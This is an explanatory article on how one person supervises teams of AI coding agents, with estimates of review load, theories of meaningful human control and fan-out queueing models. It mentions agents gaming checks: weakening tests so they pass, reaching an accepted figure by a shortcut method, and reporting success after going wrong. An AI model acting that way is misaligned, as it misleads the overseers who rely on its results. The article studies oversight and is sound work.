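# Selective human supervision of AI agent teams, and whether it keeps control meaningful as teams grow

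## Agent teams and the points where a person can step in

In selective human supervision of AI agent teams, one person directs several AI agents at once and examines only part of their work. The person might approve each agent's plan before work starts, read a few of the reports closely, answer agents' questions, or deal mostly with one agent that manages the others. So far, this practice is used mainly in software development. Coding agents now work on their own long enough that a developer can start another while the first is running, but the developer is still responsible for everything they produce. Someone who has read only a small part of the work may not be in control of it, and an arrangement that works with three agents may not work with a hundred.

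### Agents, teams and lead agents

An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools over many steps to reach a goal. A language model alone is not an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the field up to August 2026, describes an agent as a configured system S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools and handles its permissions. E is the environment in which the agent's actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The harness matters most for supervision because it contains the approval gates, logs and stop buttons. A better model does not add these controls, and a careless user can give a weak model broad credentials.

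An agent team is several agents working in parallel on parts of one job, often exchanging messages. Some teams have a lead agent, which assigns work to the others and gathers their results. The manager is the human who directs the team and answers for its work. Anthropic develops the Claude models and offers agent teams as a feature of its coding tool, Claude Code. Its *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes such teams inside the company. One agent may be responsible for data analysis while another enforces the design standard, and an agent can start other agents for particular tasks. People set the goals and review the output.

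Many developers use looser, smaller groups of agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in a Microsoft research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents side by side, each in its own session. Eight of them usually ran three sessions. The most anyone had run at once was eight, except for one person who used a cloud service to spread small, isolated problems over 20 sessions. The researchers had sought experienced users of parallel sessions, so the typical developer probably runs fewer.

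### Ten agents, half an hour

A manager might have ten software agents working on one job, such as rebuilding a company's billing system. Each agent works for about half an hour, reports back, and starts the next piece. Later, the team grows to a hundred agents.

The example is ambitious, since ten agents is more than most of the developers above had tried and half an hour is a long run by recent standards. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works after each instruction and found a median of around 45 seconds. But practice is moving in the direction of the example. In October 2025 fewer than one run in a thousand lasted 25 minutes, and by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Some users have since reported much longer runs, including a developer who wrote on Reddit in the summer of 2026 about agents that run for days without interruption.

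The manager could check several kinds of material from these ten agents. Each agent may write a plan before it starts. As it works, it takes actions, such as opening a file, editing code or running a command, and exchanges messages with other agents. At the end, it delivers a report of what it did and found, along with the finished work, here code and test results. Because the report and the work can disagree, Zhu and Cai insist that a check should compare the state of the environment with what the delegator asked for, and should not rely on the model's assessment of its own success.

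Logs of coding sessions consist mostly of agents' actions. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to logging, with 229,000 human prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about nine calls per prompt. The ratio is about fifty to one if every logged event is counted, including reasoning and command output. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected roughly 4,300 sessions from their own daily work and counted 430,000 tool calls, about a hundred per session.

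The time a person would need to read all this can be estimated from how much an agent writes in half an hour and how fast people read. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each prompt led on average to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Using 2,400 words as the output of half an hour's work gives a deliberately low estimate, which is surely too low because the median run lasts under a minute. For a high estimate, Long and colleagues, drawing on *TraceLab*, report that coding agents generate 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so an agent that wrote without a break for half an hour would produce some 46,000 to 63,000 words. This is too high because agents spend part of their time waiting for commands to finish. Long and colleagues assume a reading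 speed of 238 words a minute, an average for adults reading English non-fiction.

| Team and estimate | Words per half hour | Time to read them | Share one person could read in the half hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, low | 24,000 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 30% |
| Ten agents, high | 458,000–632,000 | 32–44 hours | 1.1–1.6% |
| A hundred agents, low | 240,000 | 17 hours | 3% |
| A hundred agents, high | 4.6–6.3 million | 320–442 hours | 0.11–0.16% |

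Even on the low estimate, a manager who did nothing but read would fall behind with four agents. The reading times also assume ordinary prose and exclude time to judge whether the work is right. Longer gaps between reports would not help if agents kept up the same pace, because the amount to read would grow in proportion to the time available to read it.

If we assume that each report is 500 words long, which seems plausible, reading only the reports from ten agents would take the manager 21 minutes. The manager would have read every report but almost nothing else. A hundred reports would take three and a half hours. Growing from ten agents to a hundred therefore changes the nature of the manager's job, because the manager can no longer hear from every agent in each round.

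### From supervisory control to coding agents

Engineers faced the problem of directing a machine without steering it long before language models existed. When an operator controls a distant machine by hand, signal delays can make the control unstable. One remedy is to let the machine run its own control loop locally while the operator sets goals, checks on it, and adjusts the instructions when something seems wrong. Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, developed this into the theory of human supervisory control, which covers systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. In his theory, the supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors the run, intervenes where needed, and learns from the outcome.

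Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, tested how well this scheme fits coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects with their usual agents, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervised. Teaching at the outset largely became part of planning, since an agent can act directly on a plan in plain language. Review of completed work, which Sheridan counts as part of monitoring, became a separate stage. The developers also identified a stage that his scheme lacks, which the researchers call Wait, when the agent runs and the developer does something else, such as starting another agent or watching YouTube. The researchers had shown the developers Sheridan's scheme before they drew their diagrams, which may partly explain the resemblance.

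The larger difference from Sheridan's model is that information waits until the person looks for it. Sheridan's operator gives instructions only occasionally but receives information from the machine continuously. A developer who has switched to another agent receives nothing from the first until checking it again, and someone managing ten agents is not following most of them at any given moment.

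### Where the manager can step in

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked what developers do about this in their daily work. The three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers sorted what they heard into four forms of oversight work:

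- A priori control is the setting of limits before the agent receives its task, through instruction files, settings for how freely it may act, and lists of things it must never do.
- Co-planning is the drafting of a plan together with the agent. Developers also cut the job into small pieces at this stage, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they wanted.
- Real-time monitoring is watching the agent's log or reasoning as it works, and pausing or stopping it.
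- Post hoc review is the checking and correcting of what it has produced.

Much earlier research treated oversight as something that happens during or after the machine's work, but a good deal of the oversight described in these interviews happened before that work began.

The study has limits that affect how well it applies to teams. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, and most worked at well-resourced firms where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. On production software, they usually delegated tasks that an agent could finish within about a minute, and runs lasted 15 to 25 minutes in only a few cases. The interviewers asked about the time before, during and after a run, and they acknowledge that the four forms partly reflect those questions. Real-time monitoring was rare, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect the reason was that the tasks were so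 small. That reason would not apply to our manager, whose agents each work for half an hour, but the number of agents makes them hard to watch.

For a team it helps to divide the ground a little more finely, into six points:

| Point | What the manager does | Form of oversight work |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions beforehand | Writes standing rules and sets permissions | A priori control |
| Plan approval | Permits a proposed course of work before it starts | Co-planning |
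| Step approval | Permits a single action, such as running one command | None of its own; settings made beforehand decide when it applies |
| Watching the work | Follows logs and output, and stops or redirects an agent | Real-time monitoring |
| Answering escalations | Deals with a question or flagged action that an agent, rule or filter has passed up | None of its own; it falls during the run |
| Review afterwards | Examines reports and finished work, then accepts, corrects or returns them | Post hoc review |

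The six points differ in how quickly they add to the person's work as the team grows. One set of instructions can serve ten agents or a hundred, though agents do not always follow instructions, and several of the developers felt they had little control over how an agent worked. The work of approving plans grows with the number of plans. The work of approving steps grows with the number of actions, so it is the first to become unmanageable. At ten actions per agent, our manager would face a request every 18 seconds with ten agents and every 1.8 seconds with a hundred. In Anthropic's data, some single prompts led to more than a hundred actions.

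These points also differ in what the manager can still prevent. At the planning stage, the manager sees only what an agent intends to do, but nothing has happened yet. When approving individual steps, the manager can stop a command that would delete a database. In a review afterward, the manager can discover the deletion, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the backups.

Developers seem to put more effort into planning agents' work and reviewing it afterward than into monitoring it as it happens. Park and colleagues marked 1,114 passages about supervision in 30 Reddit threads on coding agents, of which 366 concerned review, 204 planning and 73 monitoring. These counts are a poor guide to hours spent, because people post about what interests or annoys them. Anthropic also estimated that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session and about 20% of the decisions on how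 to carry out the plan. These percentages are rough because a model read the transcripts and attributed each decision to a person or the agent.

Escalation should spare a manager from watching the agents, provided the manager notices it. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed often did not. They most often missed requests for clarification and errors, and some returned to a session to find that the agent had been waiting for an answer. When sixteen developers tried a dashboard the researchers had built, their ratings of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19 on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of how much they felt in control of the agents rose only from 3.94 to 4.31, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. The sessions were short and did not require systematic code review, so the results are not conclusive, but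 it seems that developers can know which agent needs attention without knowing what to do about it.

### What makes supervision selective

In selective supervision, the manager chooses which plans, reports or actions to examine and leaves the rest unread. Under full review, a person examines everything before anyone relies on it. One developer in the Microsoft study read and approved every line of code for serious software because colleagues would make decisions that depended on his knowing exactly how it worked. The arithmetic above shows that one person can't review the whole output of ten agents this way, but could still review a small, critical part of it.

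At the other extreme, purely automatic monitoring leaves all the checking to tests, filters or other agents. These may examine every action, but no person reads any of it. Anthropic's teams, for instance, often give one agent a task and have a second agent verify the result. Such a check becomes part of selective supervision once it passes doubtful cases to a manager who looks at them. The manager then relies on the check to find those cases, so a fault it misses stays in work that no one reads.

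With no supervision, the agents work and someone simply uses the result. This can be reasonable. Another developer in the Microsoft study was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype whose design did not matter. But selective supervision can turn into no supervision without any visible change in the set-up. The manager still has the logs, the approval prompts and the stop button, but has stopped checking. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Their warning applies even more to a team, where a manager can spend all day on three agents while the other seven run unexamined.

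## What makes control meaningful

Control over an agent team is meaningful when a responsible person can see a serious fault, recognise it, and stop or undo it in time. A manager with a working stop button still lacks this control if the fault is in a log nobody reads, looks like ordinary code, or is found only after a billing system has charged customers twice.

Nominal approval can look much like meaningful approval from outside, but the manager who clicks "approve" has no basis for judging the plan. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) call oversight nominal when a pause button, approval prompt or progress report gives the appearance of supervision without the conditions a person needs to act on it.

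Legal accountability is also different from control. A company can name one person as answerable for everything a hundred agents do, even if that person could not have prevented any of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that some forms of liability require only a simple causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They argue that holding people responsible without the relevant kind of control is unfair and may be hard to enforce in court. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

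Being able to press stop gives a person some influence, but it may be over the wrong thing or come at the wrong moment. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop but contributes no judgment.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and governments in the debate over autonomous weapons began using the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one. They started with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They used this idea to derive two necessary conditions for control over a machine.

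Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many layers of software stand between the person and the effect. It must also respond to the relevant facts, and would have to behave differently if those facts were different. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies failed to do this. It gave good results by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

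A software agent can fail in the same way. An agent told to make the billing tests pass might correct the code or weaken the tests, and the manager would see the same passing results either way. But the agent is responding to the manager's reason for wanting the tests to pass only if it corrects the code.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. If nobody meets both requirements, there is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

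Such a gap can open even when everyone is competent and well-meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the important decisions. The commanders accept that duty but overestimate what the weapon can do. In our example, the engineer who set up the agents might know where they tend to fail and expect the manager to check, while the manager accepts responsibility but trusts the agents too much.

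This account leaves room for selective supervision, because the two philosophers do not think that control always requires a person to decide on each operation as it happens. Good instructions and limits set in advance could keep a system under control while nobody watches it. But they reject the idea that following an official procedure is enough, since the person may not understand the system well enough to carry it out. They also think that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips that check, and is later locked into a system that prevents a necessary manoeuvre, may be responsible for the collision. If the check was impossible or the designers misunderstood their own system, the designers may be responsible instead. By the same reasoning, a manager should find out whether intervention is feasible before accepting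 a team of a hundred agents.

Control in this sense does not guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is culpable for that reason.

### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person doing the overseeing. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. An overseer is effective, on their definition, if and only if four conditions hold:

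- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only what they call a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it. The knowledge does not have to be perfect.
- Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. It includes keeping one's attention on the task, which may be impossible for someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which almost nothing happens.
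- Fitting intentions are intentions suited to the role. Someone who could prevent a harm but does not care to is not an effective overseer.

The first three together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk, so the researchers summarise their view as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They say effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the stakes.

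Even a manager who means well can lack fitting intentions when roles conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who must hire the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. The manager of the billing project has a similar conflict, because they must deliver on time and also look for reasons to delay. Rules meant to encourage care can make this worse. For example, an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful result stand.

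Selective supervision fits this account fairly well. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers could gain better epistemic access by reviewing only a subset of outputs, for instance if a tool in a hiring system filtered out evaluations that were obviously fair. That depends on the tool rarely misjudging which cases are obvious. If it filtered out an unfair evaluation, the overseer would know less about that case than under full review.

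*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) turns the four conditions into advice for interface designers. It adds that satisfying work may make suitable intentions more likely, although design cannot prevent ill will. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes its own framework for high-risk uses, researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

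### One fly in place of the group

The account in *The Oversight Fallacy* comes closest to the situation of someone managing agents. Passi, who also worked on the Microsoft interviews with developers, and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. They divide effective oversight into four components:

- knowledge of what the system can and cannot do
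- observation of its actions, including intermediate steps and assumptions
- control over its behaviour, for example through limits on its tools and data
- timely intervention when something fails

Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. In the agent systems the two researchers have seen, builders tend to emphasise intervention, and sometimes control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

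One task at the laboratory shows why observation has to go beyond results. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method was to compute averages for each fly, then average those across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the figures fell within the permitted error and the run initially counted as a success. The researchers found the problem only when they reconstructed the procedure.

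Like the classifier that looked for snow, the agent had reached an acceptable answer by a method that would fail in other circumstances. With a different fly, the same method could have given a badly wrong result. A manager who checked only the agent's final figures would not have seen the fault.

Observing more of what agents do takes more time, however. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At the reading speed used earlier, the log would take half an hour. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing people cues chosen for the task instead of everything the agents do. Their evidence consists of detailed cases from test runs in one laboratory, which shows that such faults occur but not how often.

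The three accounts overlap, but they place the burden differently:

| Account | Seeing and recognising a fault | Stopping or undoing it | Who has to provide the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Someone understands the system's abilities and effects | The system responds to human reasons, including limits set in advance | Anyone in the chain of design and use |
| Sterz and colleagues | Epistemic access, supported by self-control | Causal power, with the will to use it | The overseer, helped by design and working conditions |
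| Passi and Singh | Knowledge and observation | Control and timely intervention | Builders and the organisations that deploy agents |

For a large team, the main disagreement is over how much the agents can do without the manager's attention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a good deal if the agents reliably track the manager's reasons. A manager who has not established that they do has to notice faults and deal with them, so the definition of control used here includes both.

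### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already requires something close to these conditions for certain systems. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, providers must enable the overseer, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

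- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

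The first three abilities correspond largely to epistemic access and the last two to causal power. They vary widely in how specific they are. A stop button is concrete, but "understanding" a system's limitations could mean many things, and Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what effectiveness requires. None of the five abilities concerns the number of systems that one person oversees, so a provider could give a manager all five for one agent without establishing whether the manager could use them for a hundred.

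The 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk duties, which now apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Even then, many agents will not be subject to them. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent team that rebuilds billing software would probably not qualify.

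Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because agents are meant to work largely on their own. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts when employees asked, and lost money. The failure lay in a pattern over the whole month, and a right to override an output helps little when no single output looks alarming.

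### When an oversight rule does harm

Requiring human oversight could leave people worse off than having no rule if it persuades an organisation to use a system it would otherwise have rejected. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation. He concluded that the policies lacked empirical support, since most research suggested that people could not reliably perform the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. Governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms because a human has the final say, and vendors and agencies can shift the blame to that person when something goes wrong.

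Green studies human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge considers a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. This is a narrower kind of oversight than a manager's work with agents, so his evidence does not settle whether people can approve plans or set limits for agents. But the worry about legitimacy applies to agents too. A company could cite its manager as the reason a hundred agents can safely work on its billing system, without anyone asking what the manager can catch.

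One reply is that regulators can test oversight instead of presuming it works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to trials in which overseers monitor a system for a set period. A trial would record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. Such trials require considerable expertise in human-subjects research. Supporters of oversight can also point to cases in which people caught machine errors, and Sterz and colleagues cite some of these cases.

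This reply overlaps a good deal with Green's position. He too wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that the proposed oversight has empirical support, and he wants the public to review and approve the case. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when nobody has run the trial. Green would then keep the algorithm out of the decision. This seems right where a serious fault could cause lasting harm, but too strict for a prototype that nobody depends on.

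### A measure of control

To test a manager's control, one needs to know what to count. The definition has three parts, each of which can fail, so the chance of control over a serious fault is a product:

C = S × D × T

S is the chance that the material the manager examines contains evidence of the fault. D, the detection rate, is the chance that the manager recognises the fault when the material contains such evidence. T is the chance that someone can still stop or undo the fault once the manager has recognised it. T depends partly on the agents' permissions and on whether their actions are reversible.

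Suppose one of our ten agents writes code that will charge some customers twice. The manager picks three agents at random and examines their work closely enough for the fault to be visible, so S is 0.3. Assume a detection rate of 0.6 and a 0.8 chance of correcting the code before any charges go out or reversing them later. The chance of control is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%.

Suppose that the team grows to a hundred agents while the manager still has time for three close checks, and that each agent has a 1% chance of producing a serious fault in each half-hour round.

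| | Ten agents | A hundred agents |
|---|---|---|
| S: the fault comes before the manager | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| D: the manager recognises it | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| T: someone can still stop or undo it | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C: chance of control | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| Expected serious faults per round | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Expected faults that escape control per round | 0.086 | 0.986 |

The manager of ten agents would lose control of a serious fault about once every six hours. With a hundred agents, the rate would be about once every half hour, both because there are more faults and because the manager is less likely to check each one. The inputs behind these figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the manager's attention stays fixed and the manager chooses what to check at random.

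The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. Even with perfect recognition and backups, the manager of ten agents would control only 30% of faults. With D and T at their original values, control would rise to 43% if agents or filters escalated nine in ten faults to the manager. It would stay there as the team grew, provided the manager could keep up with the escalations.

Several checks can also work together. Suppose one such fault in five is already visible in the agent's plan, and the manager reads all ten plans, recognises half of those visible faults and always prevents the ones they recognise. Plan approval alone would then give a 10% chance of control. If the plan check and the spot check failed independently, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.856), or 23%. Real checks are probably less independent because, for example, a manager who misunderstands how the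 company bills its customers may miss the same mistake in both the plan and the code.

An average can also hide the faults that matter most. Suppose half of all serious faults are obvious, with S and D both at 0.9, and half are subtle, with both at 0.1. If stopping them is always possible, the manager controls 81% of the obvious faults and 1% of the subtle ones. The average of 41% describes neither group, so a useful test would report each kind of fault separately.

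A trial could estimate C directly by planting known faults in the agents' work. If C were 14%, estimating it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 190 faults. At one fault per half-hour round, that is 95 hours of supervision. The trial would also have to count needless interventions, because a manager who immediately halted every agent would get a perfect score even though the agents did no work.

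The measure deliberately excludes a person's willingness to act, because control concerns what a person can do. A manager who recognises the double charge and could stop it, but lets it through to meet a deadline, still counts as having control. A high score therefore does not show that a person will use their control well.

### The argument for selective supervision

The case for leaving most of the agents' work unread depends on six premises. If all of them hold well enough, the manager can keep meaningful control without reviewing everything.

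1. The manager has enough attention for the chosen points. Plans approved unread, or escalations that regularly wait until the answer no longer matters, would refute this.
2. The manager recognises serious faults at those points. A low detection rate in a trial with planted faults would refute this, however confident the manager felt.
3. Plans, reports and escalations reveal the faults that matter. The agent that used one fly in place of the group is a counterexample to the general claim. For a particular team, the premise would fail if an audit of the full logs kept finding serious faults that had left no trace in anything the manager examined.
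4. What goes unchecked resembles what the manager checks, or someone can undo it. A refutation has to defeat both alternatives. It would show that serious faults are more common in the unchecked work, perhaps because the manager tends to check familiar tasks, and that some of them cause permanent harm.
5. No serious fault arises only between agents. A single case is enough to refute this as worded. One agent might store prices with tax included while another, working correctly from its own instructions, adds tax to every price. The argument could survive with a weaker premise, that such faults are rare or show up in something the manager examines.
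6. The manager can stop the work in time. To test this, one would compare how long a fault takes to cause irreversible harm with how long the manager takes to notice it, understand it and act. If the harm often comes first, the premise fails.

A premise that holds for ten agents may fail for a hundred, and the manager may not be able to tell. Managers usually notice a shortage of attention, because unanswered questions pile up. But when a fault appears in no report, or lies between two agents whose own work is sound, the manager sees only clean reports and has every reason to feel in control. The manager's experience is therefore weak evidence for the third and fifth premises. To test them, someone has to read work that the manager would normally skip.

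## How many agents one person can attend to

A manager cannot recognise a fault without time to look at the agent's work. How much time a team needs depends on neglect time, which is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the manager needs each time they attend to an agent. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers combined the two to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can run without any of them falling below an acceptable standard. The same calculation applies to software agents, although some of its assumptions fit them badly.

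### The fan-out formula

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes a robot that receives an instruction and then works unattended. The longer its user ignores it, the less effective it tends to be, because it drifts off course or meets an obstacle. Neglect time (NT) is how long the user can ignore the robot before its effectiveness drops below a chosen minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user then takes to get it working properly again, after which the cycle repeats.

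Each cycle lasts NT + IT minutes, and the robot takes up its user's attention for IT of them. One robot therefore demands a share IT / (NT + IT) of the user's time. The shares of all the robots together cannot exceed the whole of that time, so the largest number of identical robots is the inverse of one robot's share:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose each agent on the billing project works for 27 minutes and the manager then needs 3 minutes to read its report and reply. Fan-out is 30 / 3, or 10. In each half hour, the manager spends 3 minutes on each of the 10 agents and has no time left over.

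If reading a report and replying takes 6 minutes, fan-out drops to 33 / 6, or 5.5. If the agents can then work for 54 minutes at a stretch, fan-out returns to 60 / 6, or 10. The manager can run as many agents as at the start because both times have doubled.

Letting agents work longer on their own therefore raises capacity only if review time grows more slowly than working time. An agent that worked for four hours and still needed only three minutes of attention would give a fan-out of 81. If four hours of work took an hour to review, fan-out would be 5, half that of the half-hour agents.

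Time spent on instructions counts too. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders written in formal logic. The robot might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that its user would be worse off. A developer who spends an hour writing a specification for a coding agent faces the same trade-off.

### Why agents wait

Ten agents fit into the manager's half hour only if one reports exactly every three minutes. Real runs vary in length, so sometimes two agents finish together and one has to wait, while at other times none finishes and the manager is idle. The manager can't save that idle time for when several agents finish at once.

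We can estimate the delays by treating the team as a queue with a fixed number of agents, the same model engineers use for a mechanic who looks after a set of machines. We assume that runs average 27 minutes and reviews 3 minutes, that both vary widely (following exponential distributions), and that the manager takes agents in the order they finish.

An agent that finishes has to wait for everyone ahead of it, including the agent whose report the manager is reading. In a team of n agents, the average number it finds there is the number that a team of n − 1 would have there at a typical moment. If Q is that number and W is the average wait, then:

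W(n) = IT × Q(n − 1)

Q(n) = n × (W(n) + IT) / (NT + W(n) + IT)

The second line multiplies the number of agents by the share of its cycle that each spends waiting or under review. Q(0) is zero because a team of no agents has no queue, and we can calculate Q for larger teams from there, adding one agent at a time. In a team of ten, an agent that finishes its work has an average of two others ahead of it. Each review takes three minutes, so the average wait is six minutes.

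| Agents | Manager busy | Average wait for attention | Share of an agent's time spent waiting | Reports handled per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.3 minutes | 1% | 4.0 |
| 6 | 56% | 2.2 minutes | 7% | 11.2 |
| 8 | 71% | 3.8 minutes | 11% | 14.2 |
| 10 | 83% | 6.1 minutes | 17% | 16.6 |
| 12 | 92% | 9.3 minutes | 24% | 18.3 |
| 15 | 98% | 16 minutes | 35% | 19.6 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 30 minutes | 50% | 20.0 |
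| 100 | 100% | 4.5 hours | 90% | 20.0 |

Delays grow faster than the team does, well before the manager runs out of time. Adding four agents to a team of two lengthens the average wait by about two minutes, while adding four to a team of eight lengthens it by five and a half. This happens because an agent that finishes its work is more likely to find others already waiting when the manager is busier. With ten agents, the manager is still free for a sixth of the day, but agents wait six minutes on average for three minutes of attention.

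The delay is limited because an agent sends no further reports while it waits. Beyond about 15 agents, adding more lengthens the queue but barely increases the amount of work the manager handles. A hundred agents would produce the same 20 reviewed reports an hour as 20 agents, and each of the hundred would be idle nine tenths of the time.

Instead of pausing, an agent could start its next piece of work before the manager reads its last report, but this removes the ceiling. Ten agents that never paused would send about 22 reports an hour to a manager who can handle 20, leaving a backlog of about 18 reports after an eight-hour day. Each agent would also be building on work that nobody had checked. Pausing therefore reduces output, while carrying on makes it less likely that the manager can stop or undo a fault in time.

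The table is also based on the assumption that agents finish at unrelated times. If a shared test server failed and all ten agents asked for help at once, the last one helped would wait 27 minutes. Remote helpers for driverless cars can face similar surges.

### Agents nobody knows are waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the fan-out formula for unmanned aircraft. They separated three sources of delay. An aircraft may wait in a queue while the operator helps another. It waits during the interaction itself, while the operator works out what to do. It may also wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything, which can happen to someone who is overloaded and to someone who is bored. Cummings and Mitchell include the time for working out a solution in the interaction time and call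 the rest WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With the queueing delays calculated above, this comes to about six agents. In a team of six, the average wait is 2.2 minutes, and 27 / 5.2 + 1 is 6.2. The formula counts a minute of waiting the same as a minute of the manager's attention. That is reasonable for an aircraft that may be flying off course while it waits, but it gives too much weight to waiting when a coding agent has merely paused.

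Cummings and Mitchell tested their account with a simulated attack on air defences, in which one person supervised four aircraft flying preplanned missions. The operator rerouted the aircraft when something unexpected happened, and sometimes armed and fired the weapons by hand. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the main source of delay was the operator's failure to notice that an aircraft needed help. Even with management by exception, where the software acts unless the operator steps in, the prediction fell by 36%. Every run used four aircraft, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could handle the larger or smaller fleets that the formula predicted.

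Software teams have this kind of delay too, because developers often miss their agents' questions. A dashboard can shorten the wait when an agent has asked for help. It can do little when an agent has gone wrong but reports that all is well, because the delay then lasts until someone happens to look.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The manager in our table reaches that point with eight agents. If the finding holds for managers of software, seven would be a more sensible limit than the ten given by the simple formula.

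### What people managed with robots

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, measured how many simulated robots people could keep moving in a maze with ten hidden targets. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to manage, and counted how many were active on average. The first volunteers received a fixed payment, and some hardly tried. Olsen and Wood then had groups of eight race each other for cash prizes, and the average number of active robots rose.

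The robots came in three types with identical controls. Olsen and Wood varied the density of obstacles in the maze and, in another set of races, used a low-resolution display that forced people to scroll.

| Type of robot | Obstacles on 35% of the maze | Obstacles on 22% of the maze | 35%, with scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off obstacles and tries again | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
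| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

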